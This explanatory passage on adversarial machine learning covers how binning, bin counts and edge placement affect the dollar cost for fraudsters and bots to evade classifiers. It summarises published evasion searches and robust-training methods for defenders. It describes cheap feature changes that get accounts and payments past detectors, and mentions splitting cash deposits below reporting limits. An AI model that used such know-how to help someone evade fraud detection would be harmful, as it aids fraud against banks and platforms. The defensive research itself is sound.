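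### Bin moves and money

An average of 2.2 changes doesn't measure how much effort evasion takes, because some changes take much more effort than others. In the Twitter detector, going from 7 tweets to 8 crosses a bin edge and counts as one change, as does going from 28 to 56. At $2 a tweet, the price Kulynych and colleagues use in their dollar calculation, the first change costs $2 and the second costs $56.

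Counting changes can rank two evasions in the wrong order of cost. Kireev and colleagues put the cost of changing device type at $0.10, email domain at $0.20 and payment card type at $20. A search that minimises the number of changes would select changing the card type over changing both the device type and the email domain, although it costs about 67 times as much.

Move counts also can't be compared across classifiers with different numbers of bins. Suppose an attacker has to raise an account's replies from the 31st percentile to the 71st. That takes two moves with 5 quantile bins, eight with 20, and forty with 100, but the attacker sends the same replies and spends the same amount of money in each case. A defender who measured robustness in moves would wrongly conclude that evasion is twenty times harder with 100 bins than with 5.

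Dividing by the number of bins does not fully repair this. It would put the three cases on a similar footing, but it would measure effort in percentiles of the training data, and attackers don't pay by the percentile. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), use a cost function that avoids the problem by giving each feature a price per unit of change:

total cost = sum over features of (price per unit × size of the change)

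The size of the change is measured in the feature's own units, such as tweets or days, so the formula doesn't include the bins. They affect the result only through the classifier's decision, and that effect is what the defender wants to measure. The same approach works when the difficulty of a change rises unevenly with its size, as long as difficulty is calculated from the raw values.

### The cost in dollars

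Kulynych and colleagues also ran the experiment with costs in dollars. They let the attacker increase, but not decrease, only four features: the number of tweets, the number of replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet. The 2018 prices were about $2 for a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. They charged the attacker for the distance from the account's current value to the near edge of the destination bin, and found the minimal cost by uniform-cost search.

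| Confidence required | Accounts with any evasion | Cheapest | Mean | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% human | 70% | $0.02 | $35.7 | $281.6 |
| 75% human | 19% | $3.8 | $57.6 | $218.2 |

Costs per account ranged from two cents to more than $280. The edge effect would produce this kind of spread, though differences in margin and price also contribute.

The means include only accounts for which an evasion exists, roughly 29 of the 41 in the first row and 8 in the second. The highest evasion cost is lower in the second row, even though evasion is harder there, because the accounts that would have cost the most have no evasion and are excluded.

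The mean cost of evasion is a risky way to compare classifiers because it leaves out bots that cannot evade. Suppose three bots cost $10, $50 and $300 to disguise, for a mean of $120. A better classifier raises the first two costs to $20 and $80 and makes the third bot impossible to disguise. Every bot is now harder to disguise, but the mean has fallen to $50. The share of all flagged accounts that can evade on a given budget avoids this problem because accounts that cannot evade still count in the total. In the example, the share that can evade for $60 falls from two thirds to one third.

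Much of the apparent protection in the dollar experiment comes from its restrictions. Kulynych and colleagues found that an evasion was unlikely to exist once the detector was about 80% confident that an account was a bot. Yet in the first experiment, the detector was 99% confident about the automated account, which still evaded it by changing its apps and age as well as its replies. All ten evasions that Kulynych and colleagues published change the kinds of app, which is one of the changes the dollar experiment forbids. Posting through different software may well be cheap. If so, the 30% of accounts with no evasion under the restrictions could still evade the detector, and some of the others could do so for less than the amounts in the table.

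The prices of the permitted moves err in the other direction and are too low. The second replies bin covers exactly two replies, but its lower edge is at one. The calculated price of moving an account with no replies into that bin is therefore $2, although two real replies would cost $4. This $2 error hardly matters when the evasion is expensive.

Cost estimates for averages such as likes per tweet may be further off. Raising the average by one on an account with 40 tweets takes 40 likes, which would cost $1. The description of the method suggests that it charges for the change in the average itself, which gives $0.025. Adding tweets also lowers the average number of likes, so the two features are not independent.

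Kulynych and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, which is correct for an attacker limited to the four features but not for one who can also change the apps. A defender using this method should therefore assign a low price to every feature that an attacker could plausibly change, and an infinite price only to impossible moves.

### The 26-fold and 486-fold gaps

Kulynych and colleagues also compared the real minimal cost with the minimal cost for a hypothetical attacker who can use fractions. The real cost was higher by factors of up to 26 and 486. These ratios are not evidence that binning makes a classifier hundreds of times harder to evade.

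Both figures are maximums. On average, the imaginary attacker used 2.18 units, while the real one made 2.2 moves at 2 units each, or about 4.4 units, roughly twice as much.

The extreme ratios come from records that are almost across the threshold. A real attacker has to make at least one whole move, which counts as 2 units, while the imaginary attacker can make a tiny fraction of a move. If an account needs only one move, a ratio of 486 means the imaginary attacker needed about 0.004 units.

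More importantly, both attackers face the same binned classifier, so the ratio provides no information about a classifier trained on account age in days. It measures how much the real cost of evasion is underestimated when the imaginary attacker can submit a coded record that no account could produce, such as one with 1 in one age bin and 0.3 in another. That is a good reason to search over feasible records, and it was worth establishing because many robustness measures assume continuous inputs.

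A defender who wanted to know whether binning added protection would have to train a second classifier on the raw values, then search for the cheapest feasible way past each classifier, using the same accounts and dollar prices. The two classifiers should flag about the same share of real people, or the effect of a difference in threshold could be mistaken for an effect of binning. Kulynych and colleagues did not run this comparison. The staircase calculation suggests that the result would depend on how close the accounts are to the threshold and how many features the attacker can change.

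### The grid the attacker searches

Graph search can't try every value of a continuous feature, so when a classifier uses raw values, Kireev and colleagues limit the search to a grid of values. The classifier still receives the exact number, so the grid is a setting of the attack and is unrelated to binning in the model. Papers call both discretisation, which makes them easy to confuse.

A coarse search grid can overstate how much an account must change to evade detection. The unbinned detector's score falls by 0.005 per day of account age, so an account aged 1,240 days with a margin of 0.34 needs 68 more days to pass. A search that tries only multiples of 100 finds that 1,300 days is not enough and settles on 1,400, an increase of 160 days, which is more than twice what the account needs. A ten-day grid would give 70 days. Kireev and colleagues point out that a coarser grid makes the search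 easier but can miss cheaper evasions between its values.

With a binned classifier, the defender can avoid this error completely. The score changes only at bin edges, so the defender needs to try only the value in each bin nearest to the current one, provided that a larger change is never easier for the attacker. Trying bin midpoints instead would overstate the change needed. If bins are 100 days wide and the next one starts at 1,300 days, an account aged 1,299 days needs one more day to reach it, but using the midpoint would give 51. The same method is exact for boosted trees with continuous input, because their scores change only at the trees' cut-offs. A neural network on raw values has no such list of points to try.

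This difference can bias a comparison between binned and continuous classifiers. If the search is exact for the binned classifier but uses a coarse grid for the continuous one, it will overstate the cost of evading the continuous classifier and make binning look worse than it is. If the search tries only bin midpoints for the binned classifier but uses a fine grid for the continuous one, it will overstate the cost of evading the binned classifier and make binning look better than it is. A simple check is to make the grid finer until the measured cost stops falling.

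### When an exact search is too slow

Large models and many features can make an exact search impractical. The usual substitute is a greedy search, which takes the most promising move at each step and never undoes it. In the nine-record example, a search that picks the largest drop in score per dollar starts with replies, since 0.8 points for $3 is better value than 1.0 points for $5. The account still needs both age moves afterwards, so the total is $13, including an unnecessary $3 for replies.

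Greedy search often finds an evasion at or near the minimum cost. Kulynych and colleagues tried a greedy search guided by the same estimate as A*. It found the cheapest evasion for every account at 50% confidence, and at 75% its results cost at most 1.2 times the minimum. Kireev and colleagues compared uniform-cost search with their greedy search, which ranks moves by the gain in the classifier's score per dollar. The median greedy result matched the minimum cost, but the mean was 1.8 times as high and a few results cost more than 100 times the minimum.

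Those outliers are dangerous for a defender because an account that appears to cost $200 to disguise might really cost $2, and an attacker who finds the cheaper method will use it. The choice of greedy rule also affects how many evasions are found. On the IEEE-CIS card payments, with no limit on spending, Kireev and colleagues' rule found evasions for 68% of the records that the classifiers had got right, averaged over three types of model. A greedy version of A* found them for only 53%, so a defender who had tried only that version would have mistaken the difference for robustness.

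Greedy search can also work without knowledge of the model. Kulynych and colleagues demonstrated this on website fingerprinting, where a classifier guesses from encrypted traffic whether someone is visiting a monitored site. The evader here is the visitor, who adds dummy packets to protect their privacy. Guided only by the classifier's score, the search disguised all 577 traffic recordings they tried, adding an average of 12 packets to recordings of about 1,750. Existing defences added as many as 3,000 packets, and most of them still failed on a fifth or more of the recordings. The greedy result is an upper limit on the minimum number of added packets needed, so fewer may have been enough.

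For a linear model on one-hot features, a defender can find lower and upper limits on the cost of evasion without an exact search. The imaginary attacker gives the lower limit, and the greedy search gives the upper one. A record is safe against the moves in the graph if its lower limit is above the attack budget, and unsafe if the greedy search finds an evasion within the budget. Only the remaining records need the exact search. When the cost is in dollars, the defender has to compute the lower limit from the prices, as in the nine-record example, by finding the largest drop in score per dollar that any move offers.

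## Choosing how many bins to use and where to put the edges

Once a defender can measure the least effort needed to evade the classifier, they can tune the number of bins and the position of each edge. The effect of these choices on evasion is hard to predict, so the defender has to build several versions and measure the accuracy of each and the least effort needed to evade it.

### A procedure for choosing

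The defender starts by listing the features an attacker can change and working out how the price of each change depends on its size. A fraudster cannot rewrite a credit bureau's records, so a feature taken from them can have as many bins as accuracy supports. A fraudster can change stated income, and in their 2023 experiments on the Bank Account Fraud data, Kireev and colleagues put the price at about $10, the cost of a false payslip. The payslip can show any income, so the width of the bins hardly matters. Width matters most when the price rises with the size of the change, as it does for replies at $2 each.

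The defender next estimates what a fraudster would pay to cross each candidate edge. The candidates can come from a fine grid, such as 100 quantile bins. For each fraud record the classifier catches, the defender finds the nearest edge where crossing would lower the fraud score, then multiplies the distance to it by the price of changing the feature by one unit. An edge that many of these records could cross for a dollar or two is a poor place for a large change in score.

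The defender then trains the classifier with, say, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 100 bins per changeable feature, and sets each version's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of honest customers. The defender runs the search for the cheapest evasion on the same fraud records for each version, then plots PR-AUC against the share of fraud that can evade for less than a chosen budget, such as $50. The defender can discard any version that does worse than another on both measures. Few banks would want to move from 10 bins to 20, for example, if that raised PR-AUC by 0.002 but also raised the share of fraud that can evade for less than $50 from 20% to 35%.

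The search must be able to move records between one-hot bins, and many standard attacks on tabular data rarely do this. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, two common methods changed 99% of the numerical features in one test and none of the categorical ones. An attack that leaves every record in its original bins would make a binned classifier look safe at any bin count.

The comparison also needs plenty of fraud records. With 41 accounts, the number in the Twitter experiment, a measured evasion rate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 625 accounts. Testing every version on the same accounts makes the comparison more precise, because much of the sampling error then affects all versions alike. The defender should still keep some accounts aside for a final check, because the version that scores best does so partly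 by chance.

Trying every combination of bin counts is impractical, since five options for each of ten features make nearly ten million classifiers. A workable shortcut is to start with the most accurate version, see which features the easiest evasions use, and coarsen the bins of those features one feature at a time. Each change requires a new search for evasions across the whole classifier, because an attacker who finds one feature harder to manipulate will switch to another.

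### One skewed feature at four bin counts

Payment amounts show how the number of bins affects the distance to an edge. Suppose the share of payments above $x is 60/(60 + x), so half are above $60, a fifth are above $240 and a twentieth are above $1,140. Larger payments look riskier, so a fraudster can lower the score by taking less money.

Suppose also that the amount contributes up to 2 points to the fraud score, in proportion to the payment's rank among all payments. The binned classifier gives every payment in a bin the contribution at the bin's middle rank. A payment exactly on an edge belongs to the lower bin. The table shows a $70 payment and a $500 payment.

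| Quantile bins | Next edge below $70 | Distance | Next edge below $500 | Distance | Score drop per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $60 | $10 | $60 | $440 | 1.00 |
| 5 | $40 | $30 | $240 | $260 | 0.40 |
| 20 | $60 | $10 | $340 | $160 | 0.10 |
| 100 | $68 | $2 | $485 | $15 | 0.02 |

With 20 bins, the $70 payment falls in the $60 to $73 bin, and the $500 payment falls in the $340 to $540 bin. Both bins hold 5% of payments, and leaving either one lowers the score by 0.10, but the second is 15 times as wide. Quantile edges are closer together where payments are dense, so a smaller change in the amount is enough to reach one.

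That is a problem if the fraud is also in the dense part of the range. Bots often are, because many have few replies or likes. Six of the ten altered accounts that Kulynych and colleagues published moved from the lowest replies bin to the next one, which takes at most two more replies.

The distance to the next edge only partly determines how far a payment must fall, because with finer bins each crossing also removes less of the margin. If the fraudster has to remove a margin of 0.45, the $70 payment must fall by $10 with 2 bins, $55 with 5, $44 with 20 and $43 with 100, compared with $43 without binning. The $500 payment must fall by $440, $410, $389 and $378 respectively, compared with $379 without binning. The required reduction depends heavily on where the payment sits relative to the edges when there are very few bins, but with 100 bins it is almost exactly the same as without binning.

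Lowering a payment by $1 may cost a fraudster less than $1. A fraudster who can make two payments of $250 instead of one of $500 loses nothing, unless the classifier also counts payments or adds up their amounts.

### Why the worst bin count can be in the middle

When the attacker can choose among several features, the cost of evasion depends differently on the number of bins, as the staircase calculation can show. Suppose the attacker can change ten features, moving a feature across its whole range costs $400, and disguising a record without bins would cost $20.

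| Bins per feature | Price of one full bin width | Crossings needed | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 | 1 | $18.18 |
| 4 | $100 | 1 | $9.09 |
| 20 | $20 | 1 | $1.82 |
| 40 | $10 | 2 | $2.73 |
| 200 | $2 | 10 | $10.00 |
| 2,000 | $0.20 | 100 | $19.00 |

The cost is lowest with 20 bins, where a single crossing removes exactly the margin. With fewer bins, one crossing is still enough but the nearest edge is further away. With more bins, the attacker needs so many crossings that the advantage of starting near a few edges fades. (The calculation assumes that every feature has a useful edge to cross. In practice some features are already in their best bin, so the first rows understate the cost.)

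Records have different margins, so no single bin count is the worst for all of them. The table shows why a drop in robustness from 10 to 20 bins doesn't mean that robustness will keep falling as a defender adds bins, since it may already be near its lowest point. Very fine bins return the classifier to roughly its unbinned robustness, which may be higher than its robustness with a moderate number of bins.

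### How published studies chose

Kulynych and colleagues chose 20 bins based on accuracy in cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. An earlier version of the paper describes attacks on models with between 5 and 100 bins, but it gives detailed search results for the 20-bin model. It also measures the size of an attacker's changes in bin moves, which are not comparable between models with different numbers of bins.

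In 2023, Kireev and colleagues used 10 bins for every numerical feature because more bins brought no further improvement. They do not describe this as a test of robustness, and such a test would have been uninformative for features like income, where their prices make a change cost the same whatever its size. One of their control experiments suggests that having fewer values is not enough to make a classifier robust. When they merged values at random in the Bank Account Fraud data, a boosted-tree model's clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to as low as 68.8%, and its robust accuracy fell from 49.1% to between 44.7% and 47.3%.

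The most accurate number of bins also depends on how much training data there is. Liu and colleagues compared 5, 10 and 100 bins on SUSY, a dataset of simulated particle collisions. With all the training data, logistic regression scored 85.9, 86.7 and 87.1 out of 100. With 1% of the data, it scored 85.6, 86.0 and 83.7, so 100 bins was the best choice with all the data and the worst with 1%. A fraud team that repeats the same accuracy test each year as its data grow could therefore end up with finer and finer bins, which would change how hard the classifier is to evade without anyone having decided to change it.

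The same paper tests a method that uses several bin counts at once, drawn from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and keeps the best-performing half of the binned features. This often improves accuracy, but it could make some edges unusually useful to attackers. If the bins are quantiles, every edge in the 10-bin version is also an edge in the finer versions. An attacker who moves a value across one of these shared edges changes its bin in every version, so a single change may lower the score several times.

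No published study of fraud or bot data appears to vary only the number of bins and measure how difficult evasion is. The evidence on bin counts is therefore indirect and comes from studies of malware and images.

### Yes-or-no features in PDF malware detection

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) report the most striking result in favour of coarse bins in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They studied a version of PDFRate, a detector of malicious PDF files, that used 135 features such as file size and counts of particular keywords. They trained one model on the numerical values and another only on whether each value was zero, which in effect gave each feature two bins.

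EvadeML tries to get malicious PDFs past a detector by repeatedly deleting, inserting and swapping parts of them. It keeps the versions that the detector scores as least suspicious and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still do harm. Starting from 100 malicious files, EvadeML got 98 past the numerical model and none past the yes-or-no model. On unaltered files, both models ranked a malicious file above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time.

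A likely reason is that raising a keyword count from 40 to 60 doesn't change a yes-or-no feature. To change one, the attacker has to add the first item of some type or remove the last, and removing it can break the attack. Tong and colleagues identified four features in the yes-or-no model that an attacker could not change in isolation without disabling the malware.

Other attacks in the same paper were more successful. Mimicry+ makes a malicious file resemble the harmless files that the detector scores as safest. Tong and colleagues found that models able to resist EvadeML, among which they include the yes-or-no PDFRate, could be quite vulnerable to Mimicry+. They also tested MalGAN, which trains a neural network to add features that make malware look harmless, on three detectors with yes-or-no features, including PDFRate. In most cases, every altered example got through. A defender who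 relied only on the perfect score against EvadeML would therefore have badly overestimated the protection.

MalGAN succeeded by only adding features. A bin edge between zero and one makes a feature hard to remove, because the attacker has to remove every instance, but adding the feature takes only one instance. The same would be true of a bot detector that recorded only whether an account had ever sent a reply. An attacker could change that feature with one reply, which would cost $2 at the prices in the Twitter study.

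### Images reduced to four brightness levels

In *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) reduced the brightness levels in each colour channel of an image from 256 to 4, which is the same as using four equal-width bins of 64 levels each. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, then let an attacker change every value by a limited amount.

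| Largest change allowed (out of 255) | 256 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 82.0% |
| 8 | 61.1% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 55.2% | 79.3% |
| 32 | 47.1% | 39.6% |

For changes of up to 16, the classifier with four levels lost less than 3 percentage points, while the ordinary one lost 31. At 32 the order reversed, as one would expect if many more values could now reach an edge. (In a shorter training run, the classifier with four levels held up best at 32 as well, so the reversal is not certain.)

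The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the slope of the classifier's error once and moves every value by the full allowance in whichever direction increases the error. The attacker had full knowledge of the model but took only one step. A stronger attack would take many small steps and recalculate the slope each time. Panda and colleagues say that resisting such attacks requires adversarial training.

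Accuracy with four levels was slightly higher when the attacker could change values by up to 16 than when the limit was 8. An attacker with the larger limit can also make the smaller changes, so the best possible attack would do at least as well at 16. The single-step attack evidently missed some evasions, and later work found other failures in defences of this kind. These are further reasons not to choose four bins for a fraud classifier based on these figures.

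### The closest test of bin count alone

In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) varied only the classifier's number of bins. A weightless neural network stores patterns of zeros and ones from the training data in tables, and classifies a new input by counting how many of the input's patterns it has stored for each class. It produces the zeros and ones by thermometer coding, which compares each value with a series of edges and records a one for every edge the value reaches. Unlike one-hot coding, this preserves the order of the bins.

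The classifier was tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one, two, four and six evenly spaced edges per pixel. The attack repeatedly picked a random pixel and moved its value just across a neighbouring edge. It kept changes that reduced the correct digit's lead over the other digits. Early in the search, it also kept some changes that did not, to avoid getting stuck. The Euclidean distance between the original and altered images could not exceed 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

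| Edges per pixel | Bins per pixel | Attack success | Black pixels the attacker could move across an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 62.0% | 36 |
| 2 | 3 | 75.5% | 81 |
| 4 | 5 | 90.0% | 225 |
| 6 | 7 | 95.0% | 441 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0% throughout, so the extra bins bought almost nothing and made the attack far more successful.

The last column, which follows from the distance limit, helps to explain why. With one edge at 0.5, moving a black pixel across it adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared distance, which is limited to 3² = 9, so the attacker can move 36 black pixels across the edge. With six edges, the first is at 1/7, and the attacker can move 441. The position of the first edge matters a lot because about 81% of the pixels in the test images are black. Coarse bins would not have had such a clear advantage if the pixel values had been evenly spread.

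The importance of that first edge was even clearer in a second attack, which used a substitute model and could change each pixel by at most 0.15. Only 10.3% of pixels could move into another bin with four edges, but all of them could with six, because the first edge was then at 1/7, or about 0.143, which is within the 0.15 limit. In the strongest version of the attack, the share of altered images that also fooled the real classifier rose from 25% with four edges to 40% with six.

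This is good evidence that bin count can affect robustness without affecting accuracy, but a fraud team cannot copy the numbers. An image has 784 pixels that are equally hard to change, while a payment has perhaps a handful of changeable features, some much harder to change than others. The result is more useful for features where many accounts share the same value, such as zero replies. For these, the distance from the shared value to the first edge may matter more than the number of edges beyond it.

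Coutinho and colleagues also tested three network intrusion datasets, which are closer to fraud data. They used between 1 and 32 edges per feature but averaged the published results over all these settings, which hides the effect of the bin count. The attacks also changed features in ways that real network traffic might not allow.

### Putting edges where they are expensive to cross

For a given number of bins, the defender can still choose where the edges go. Coutinho and colleagues tested this with a second weightless network, changing only the positions of the six edges per pixel. One version spaced the edges evenly. The other used each pixel's average and spread in the training data to place edges where values were most common, much as quantile binning does.

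The data-driven edges gave slightly better accuracy on clean data than evenly spaced edges, 95.2% against 94.2%. But randomly moving every pixel up or down by 0.1 cut accuracy with data-driven edges to 10.1%, no better than guessing among ten digits, while accuracy with even spacing stayed at 94.3%. The drop is surprising because random changes are normally much weaker than an attack.

This probably happened because many pixels hardly vary. If a pixel has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, four data-driven edges all fall between 0.757 and 0.843, so a move from 0.75 to 0.85 crosses all of them. A fraud feature that is nearly constant among training records could have the same problem, and a minimum distance between edges would prevent it.

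On the intrusion data, even spacing also did better than data-driven edges under random changes. When every feature moved up or down by up to 0.3 of its range, the standard network's Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect verdicts, about 0 for guessing) was 0.230 with even spacing and 0.035 with data-driven edges. Both scores are too low for a usable detector, so even spacing is not a sufficient defence.

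Even spacing is also only a stand-in for the defender's actual goal, which is to have edges that few fraudsters can cross with a small change. In the payment example, 2% of all payments are within $5 above an edge at $60, compared with 0.3% for an edge at $240. If both edges were equally useful for accuracy, the one at $240 would be better. Fraudulent payments may not follow the overall distribution, so the defender should count known fraud records instead.

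Coutinho and colleagues use a similar count to guarantee some verdicts. They count the edges within the attacker's reach across all features, and if there are none, no permitted change can alter the verdict. A fraud team can do this in dollars by checking whether any useful edge costs less than the attack budget to reach. For a one-hot scorecard, the defender can also find the largest fall in score that the whole budget could buy in each feature separately, and add these up. If the total is smaller than the record's margin, the record is safe, because a real attacker would have to divide the budget among the features.

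### Keeping the weights in order

If the weights don't rise steadily from bin to bin, an attacker can lower its score by doing more of the suspicious activity, as with the bot that evaded detection by posting one more tweet. Merging the bins that are out of order prevents this. In that example, the weights for 0–9, 10–19, 20–29 and 30–39 tweets a day were 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. If the middle two bins hold the same number of accounts, merging them gives a weight of about 0.6, so the weights rise from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9. The bot with 19 tweets a day then gains nothing by posting a twentieth, and has to drop ten tweets a day to reach a bin with a lower weight.

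The defender repeats the merging until every weight is in order, then retrains the classifier, because merging bins in one feature can change the best weights in the others. Merging mainly removes bins where the data are too noisy to support separate ones, so it may reduce accuracy only slightly. It does reduce accuracy when the out-of-order weights reflect real differences in risk, as with long-dormant accounts. A separate feature for a sudden return to activity could capture that risk without creating a peak in the age weights.

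### When people know where the edge is

Once people know where a bin edge is, some change their behavior to stay on one side of it, so new records are distributed differently from the training data. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. This threshold is public, and staying below it may take only one extra visit to the bank, so some customers deposit slightly less or split a large sum into several deposits. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a federal crime called structuring.

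A fraud classifier with an edge at $10,000 would give customers who already stay below that amount a second reason to do so. An edge at a published limit or a round number is easy to guess, and an attacker who can query the classifier may find the others. The defender's estimate of how many records lie close to an edge will therefore probably become too low once the classifier is in use. Repeating the count on recent data would show a growing cluster on the side of the edge that favours the attacker.

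Giving that cluster its own bin with a high weight, perhaps from $9,000 to $10,000, would catch people who have not noticed the change, but it would also create the sort of peak that ordered weights are meant to prevent. Someone planning to deposit $9,900 could escape the bin by depositing $8,900 and bringing the rest another day. A total of all cash deposits over the previous month would be harder to manipulate, because splitting a sum leaves the total unchanged. The customer could lower it only by depositing less, waiting longer or using another account.

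## Merging values that an attacker can swap cheaply

Fraudsters look for values they can swap cheaply. When the price of a change rises with its size, these are mostly the numerically close values that binning groups together. Categories have no numerical order, so they need to be grouped by the price of switching instead. For example, moving between two free email services may cost a few cents, while an address from a paid internet provider may cost $50. If the classifier treats the two free services as one value, a fraudster gains nothing by switching between them.

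Kireev and colleagues built a training method on this idea in their 2023 work on robust embeddings. The method bins the numeric features, so every feature has a fixed list of possible values. A neural network then trains against a simulated attacker with a fixed budget and learns an embedding, a short list of numbers, for each value. Values that an attacker could profitably swap tend to end up with similar embeddings. The method merges the values whose embeddings are closest and trains ordinary boosted trees or random forests on the merged values.

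### Pricing every swap

A cost matrix holds the price of changing each value of a feature into each of the others. This invented one covers an email domain with four possible values, where "closed" is a provider that no longer accepts new customers:

| Current value | To free A | To free B | To paid | To closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free A | $0 | $0.10 | $50 | impossible |
| Free B | $0.10 | $0 | $50 | impossible |
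| Paid | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0 | impossible |
| Closed | $0.10 | $0.10 | $50 | $0 |

Prices in the Bank Account Fraud experiments depend on direction too. Replacing a valid phone number with an invalid one costs $0.10, and the reverse costs $10. The number of email addresses linked to a device can rise for $0.10 but can never fall. (In the calculations, $10,000 stands in for "impossible".)

### A simulated attacker fast enough for training

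Adversarial training needs a new attack on the training records in every pass through the data. A graph search over real records takes 1 to 10 seconds per record, so one pass through 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days. The networks for IEEE-CIS trained for up to 400 passes.

Kireev and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker use fractions, as Kulynych and colleagues did with their imaginary attacker. The one-hot code for Free A is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the simulated attacker can change it to a mix such as (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), as long as no entry is negative and the entries sum to one. A partial swap costs the same fraction of the full swap's price, so this mix costs 0.3 × $0.10 = $0.03. Because the code can change gradually, the attack can follow the slope of the classifier's error, which is much faster than trying swaps one at a time.

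After a step along the slope, the fractions usually no longer sum to one or the change exceeds the budget, so two projections correct the result. Suppose the budget is $1 and a step produces (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0), which sums to 1.6. One projection finds the nearest code with no negative fractions and a sum of one, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0). That code costs $15.01, nearly all of it for the paid domain. The other projection finds the nearest change that fits the budget. It shrinks the expensive part most and gives about (0.6, 0.099, 0.02, 0), but these fractions sum to only 0.72.

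Dykstra's algorithm, a standard method for satisfying several constraints at once, alternates between the two projections and records what each one removed. It converges to the nearest code that meets both constraints, here about (0.74, 0.24, 0.02, 0). Kireev and colleagues run 20 rounds of it after each of the attack's 20 steps.

That last code also shows a flaw in the relaxation. Two percent of a $50 address fits a $1 budget, but nobody can buy 2% of an address. The network therefore learns to resist some changes that an attacker with $1 could not make, which may reduce its clean accuracy. The flaw was worse in an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which did not require the fractions to sum to one. That earlier method had lower clean and robust accuracy at every budget they compared.

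### From vectors to merged values

The network turns a mixed code into a vector by averaging the vectors of the values in it, weighted by their fractions. If free A and free B had identical vectors, mixing them would not change the input to the later layers.

Ordinary adversarial training does not guarantee that the vectors for A and B end up close. It adjusts the vectors and the later layers at the same time, so the vectors can stay far apart if the later layers learn to ignore the difference. A decision tree receives only the vectors, so it does not benefit from what the later layers learned.

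Kireev and colleagues instead alternate between two training phases. In one, they hold the vectors fixed and train the later layers on unaltered records. In the other, they hold the later layers fixed and train only the vectors, using attacked records. The later layers never train on attacked records, so the robustness has to come from the vectors.

After training, the four values might have these vectors:

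| Value | Vector |
|---|---|
| Free A | (0.50, 0.40) |
| Free B | (0.52, 0.41) |
| Paid | (−0.80, 0.30) |
| Closed | (−0.90, 0.90) |

The vectors for A and B are 0.02 apart, those for paid and closed are 0.61 apart, and every other pair is at least 1.30 apart. A tree could still separate A from B by splitting the first number at 0.51, so the method has to make similar vectors identical.

The method sorts the distances between values of the same feature and uses a setting between 0 and 1 to choose a cut-off. It then forms groups in which no two values are further apart than the cut-off, and replaces each value's vector with its group's average. If the setting is the share of pairs that fall within the cut-off, 0.2 covers only the closest of the six pairs here. A and B both become (0.51, 0.405), so no tree can separate them.

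A defender could have found this merger from the cost matrix, but choosing mergers by price alone can also produce unnecessary ones. Moving from a paid domain to a free one costs $0.10, but if the classifier scores free domains as riskier, the move only hurts the fraudster. The simulated attacker gains nothing from it, so training does not bring those two vectors closer together.

### Results on three datasets

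The researchers tested the finished classifiers with a graph search over real records, so the measurement used no fractions. The attacker could spend $10 on IEEE-CIS, $1 on Bank Account Fraud and $100 on Credit, a set of about 20 million simulated card payments. These budgets cover most of the changes that the cost matrices allow.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean, unmerged | Robust, unmerged | Clean, merged | Robust, merged |
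|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6% | 48.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Bank Account Fraud, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Bank Account Fraud, $1 | Random forest | 72.3% | 42.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Credit, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |
| Credit, $100 | Random forest | 78.0% | 55.2% | 73.4% | 66.7% |

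Half the records in these balanced datasets are fraudulent, and the attacker alters only those. The 27.3-point drop for unmerged LightGBM on IEEE-CIS therefore means about 55% of frauds were caught in their original form but could be altered to get through for $10 or less. After merging, that share was below 2%. A classifier that approved everything would score 50% on both measures, so under attack the unmerged classifiers on Bank Account Fraud did worse than having no fraud detection.

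Two earlier ways of training robust trees, which limit the size of a change but ignore its price, did much worse. On IEEE-CIS, one gave random forests 69.0% clean and robust accuracy, 12 points below the merged forest. The other took almost four hours to train boosted stumps (trees with a single split each), which had 11.1% robust accuracy. Merged stumps reached 66.3%, and learning the vectors took under ten minutes.

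Is the protection worth the lost clean accuracy? That depends on how many fraudsters would adapt. If a share *a* of the frauds are altered as well as the budget allows, then on Bank Account Fraud the two LightGBM models have these accuracies:

unmerged: 74.1 − 24.9*a*

merged: 68.1 − 0.6*a*

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.25, so merging is worthwhile once more than about a quarter of fraudsters adapt. The share at which they are equal is about 7% on IEEE-CIS and 57% on Credit.

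This calculation weights a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged customer equally, and it uses data in which half the records are fraud. Far fewer real applications are fraudulent. If 1% of 100,000 applications are fraudulent and the error rates are the same for both classes, the six-point loss in accuracy on Bank Account Fraud means 60 more missed frauds and about 5,900 more honest applicants flagged. Jesus and colleagues warn that losing a few percentage points of predictive performance often means millions in fraud losses. A bank would also set a much stricter threshold for flagging people, and accuracy on balanced data gives little idea of how a merged classifier performs at that threshold.

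Some of the loss of clean accuracy comes from the network that learns the vectors. The figures above use TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. When Kireev and colleagues used FT-Transformer, a newer network, LightGBM with merged values reached 71.4% on Bank Account Fraud both with and without an attack. This reduces the loss from 6.0 points to 2.7 and the break-even share to about 11%.

### Why the gains on Credit were smaller

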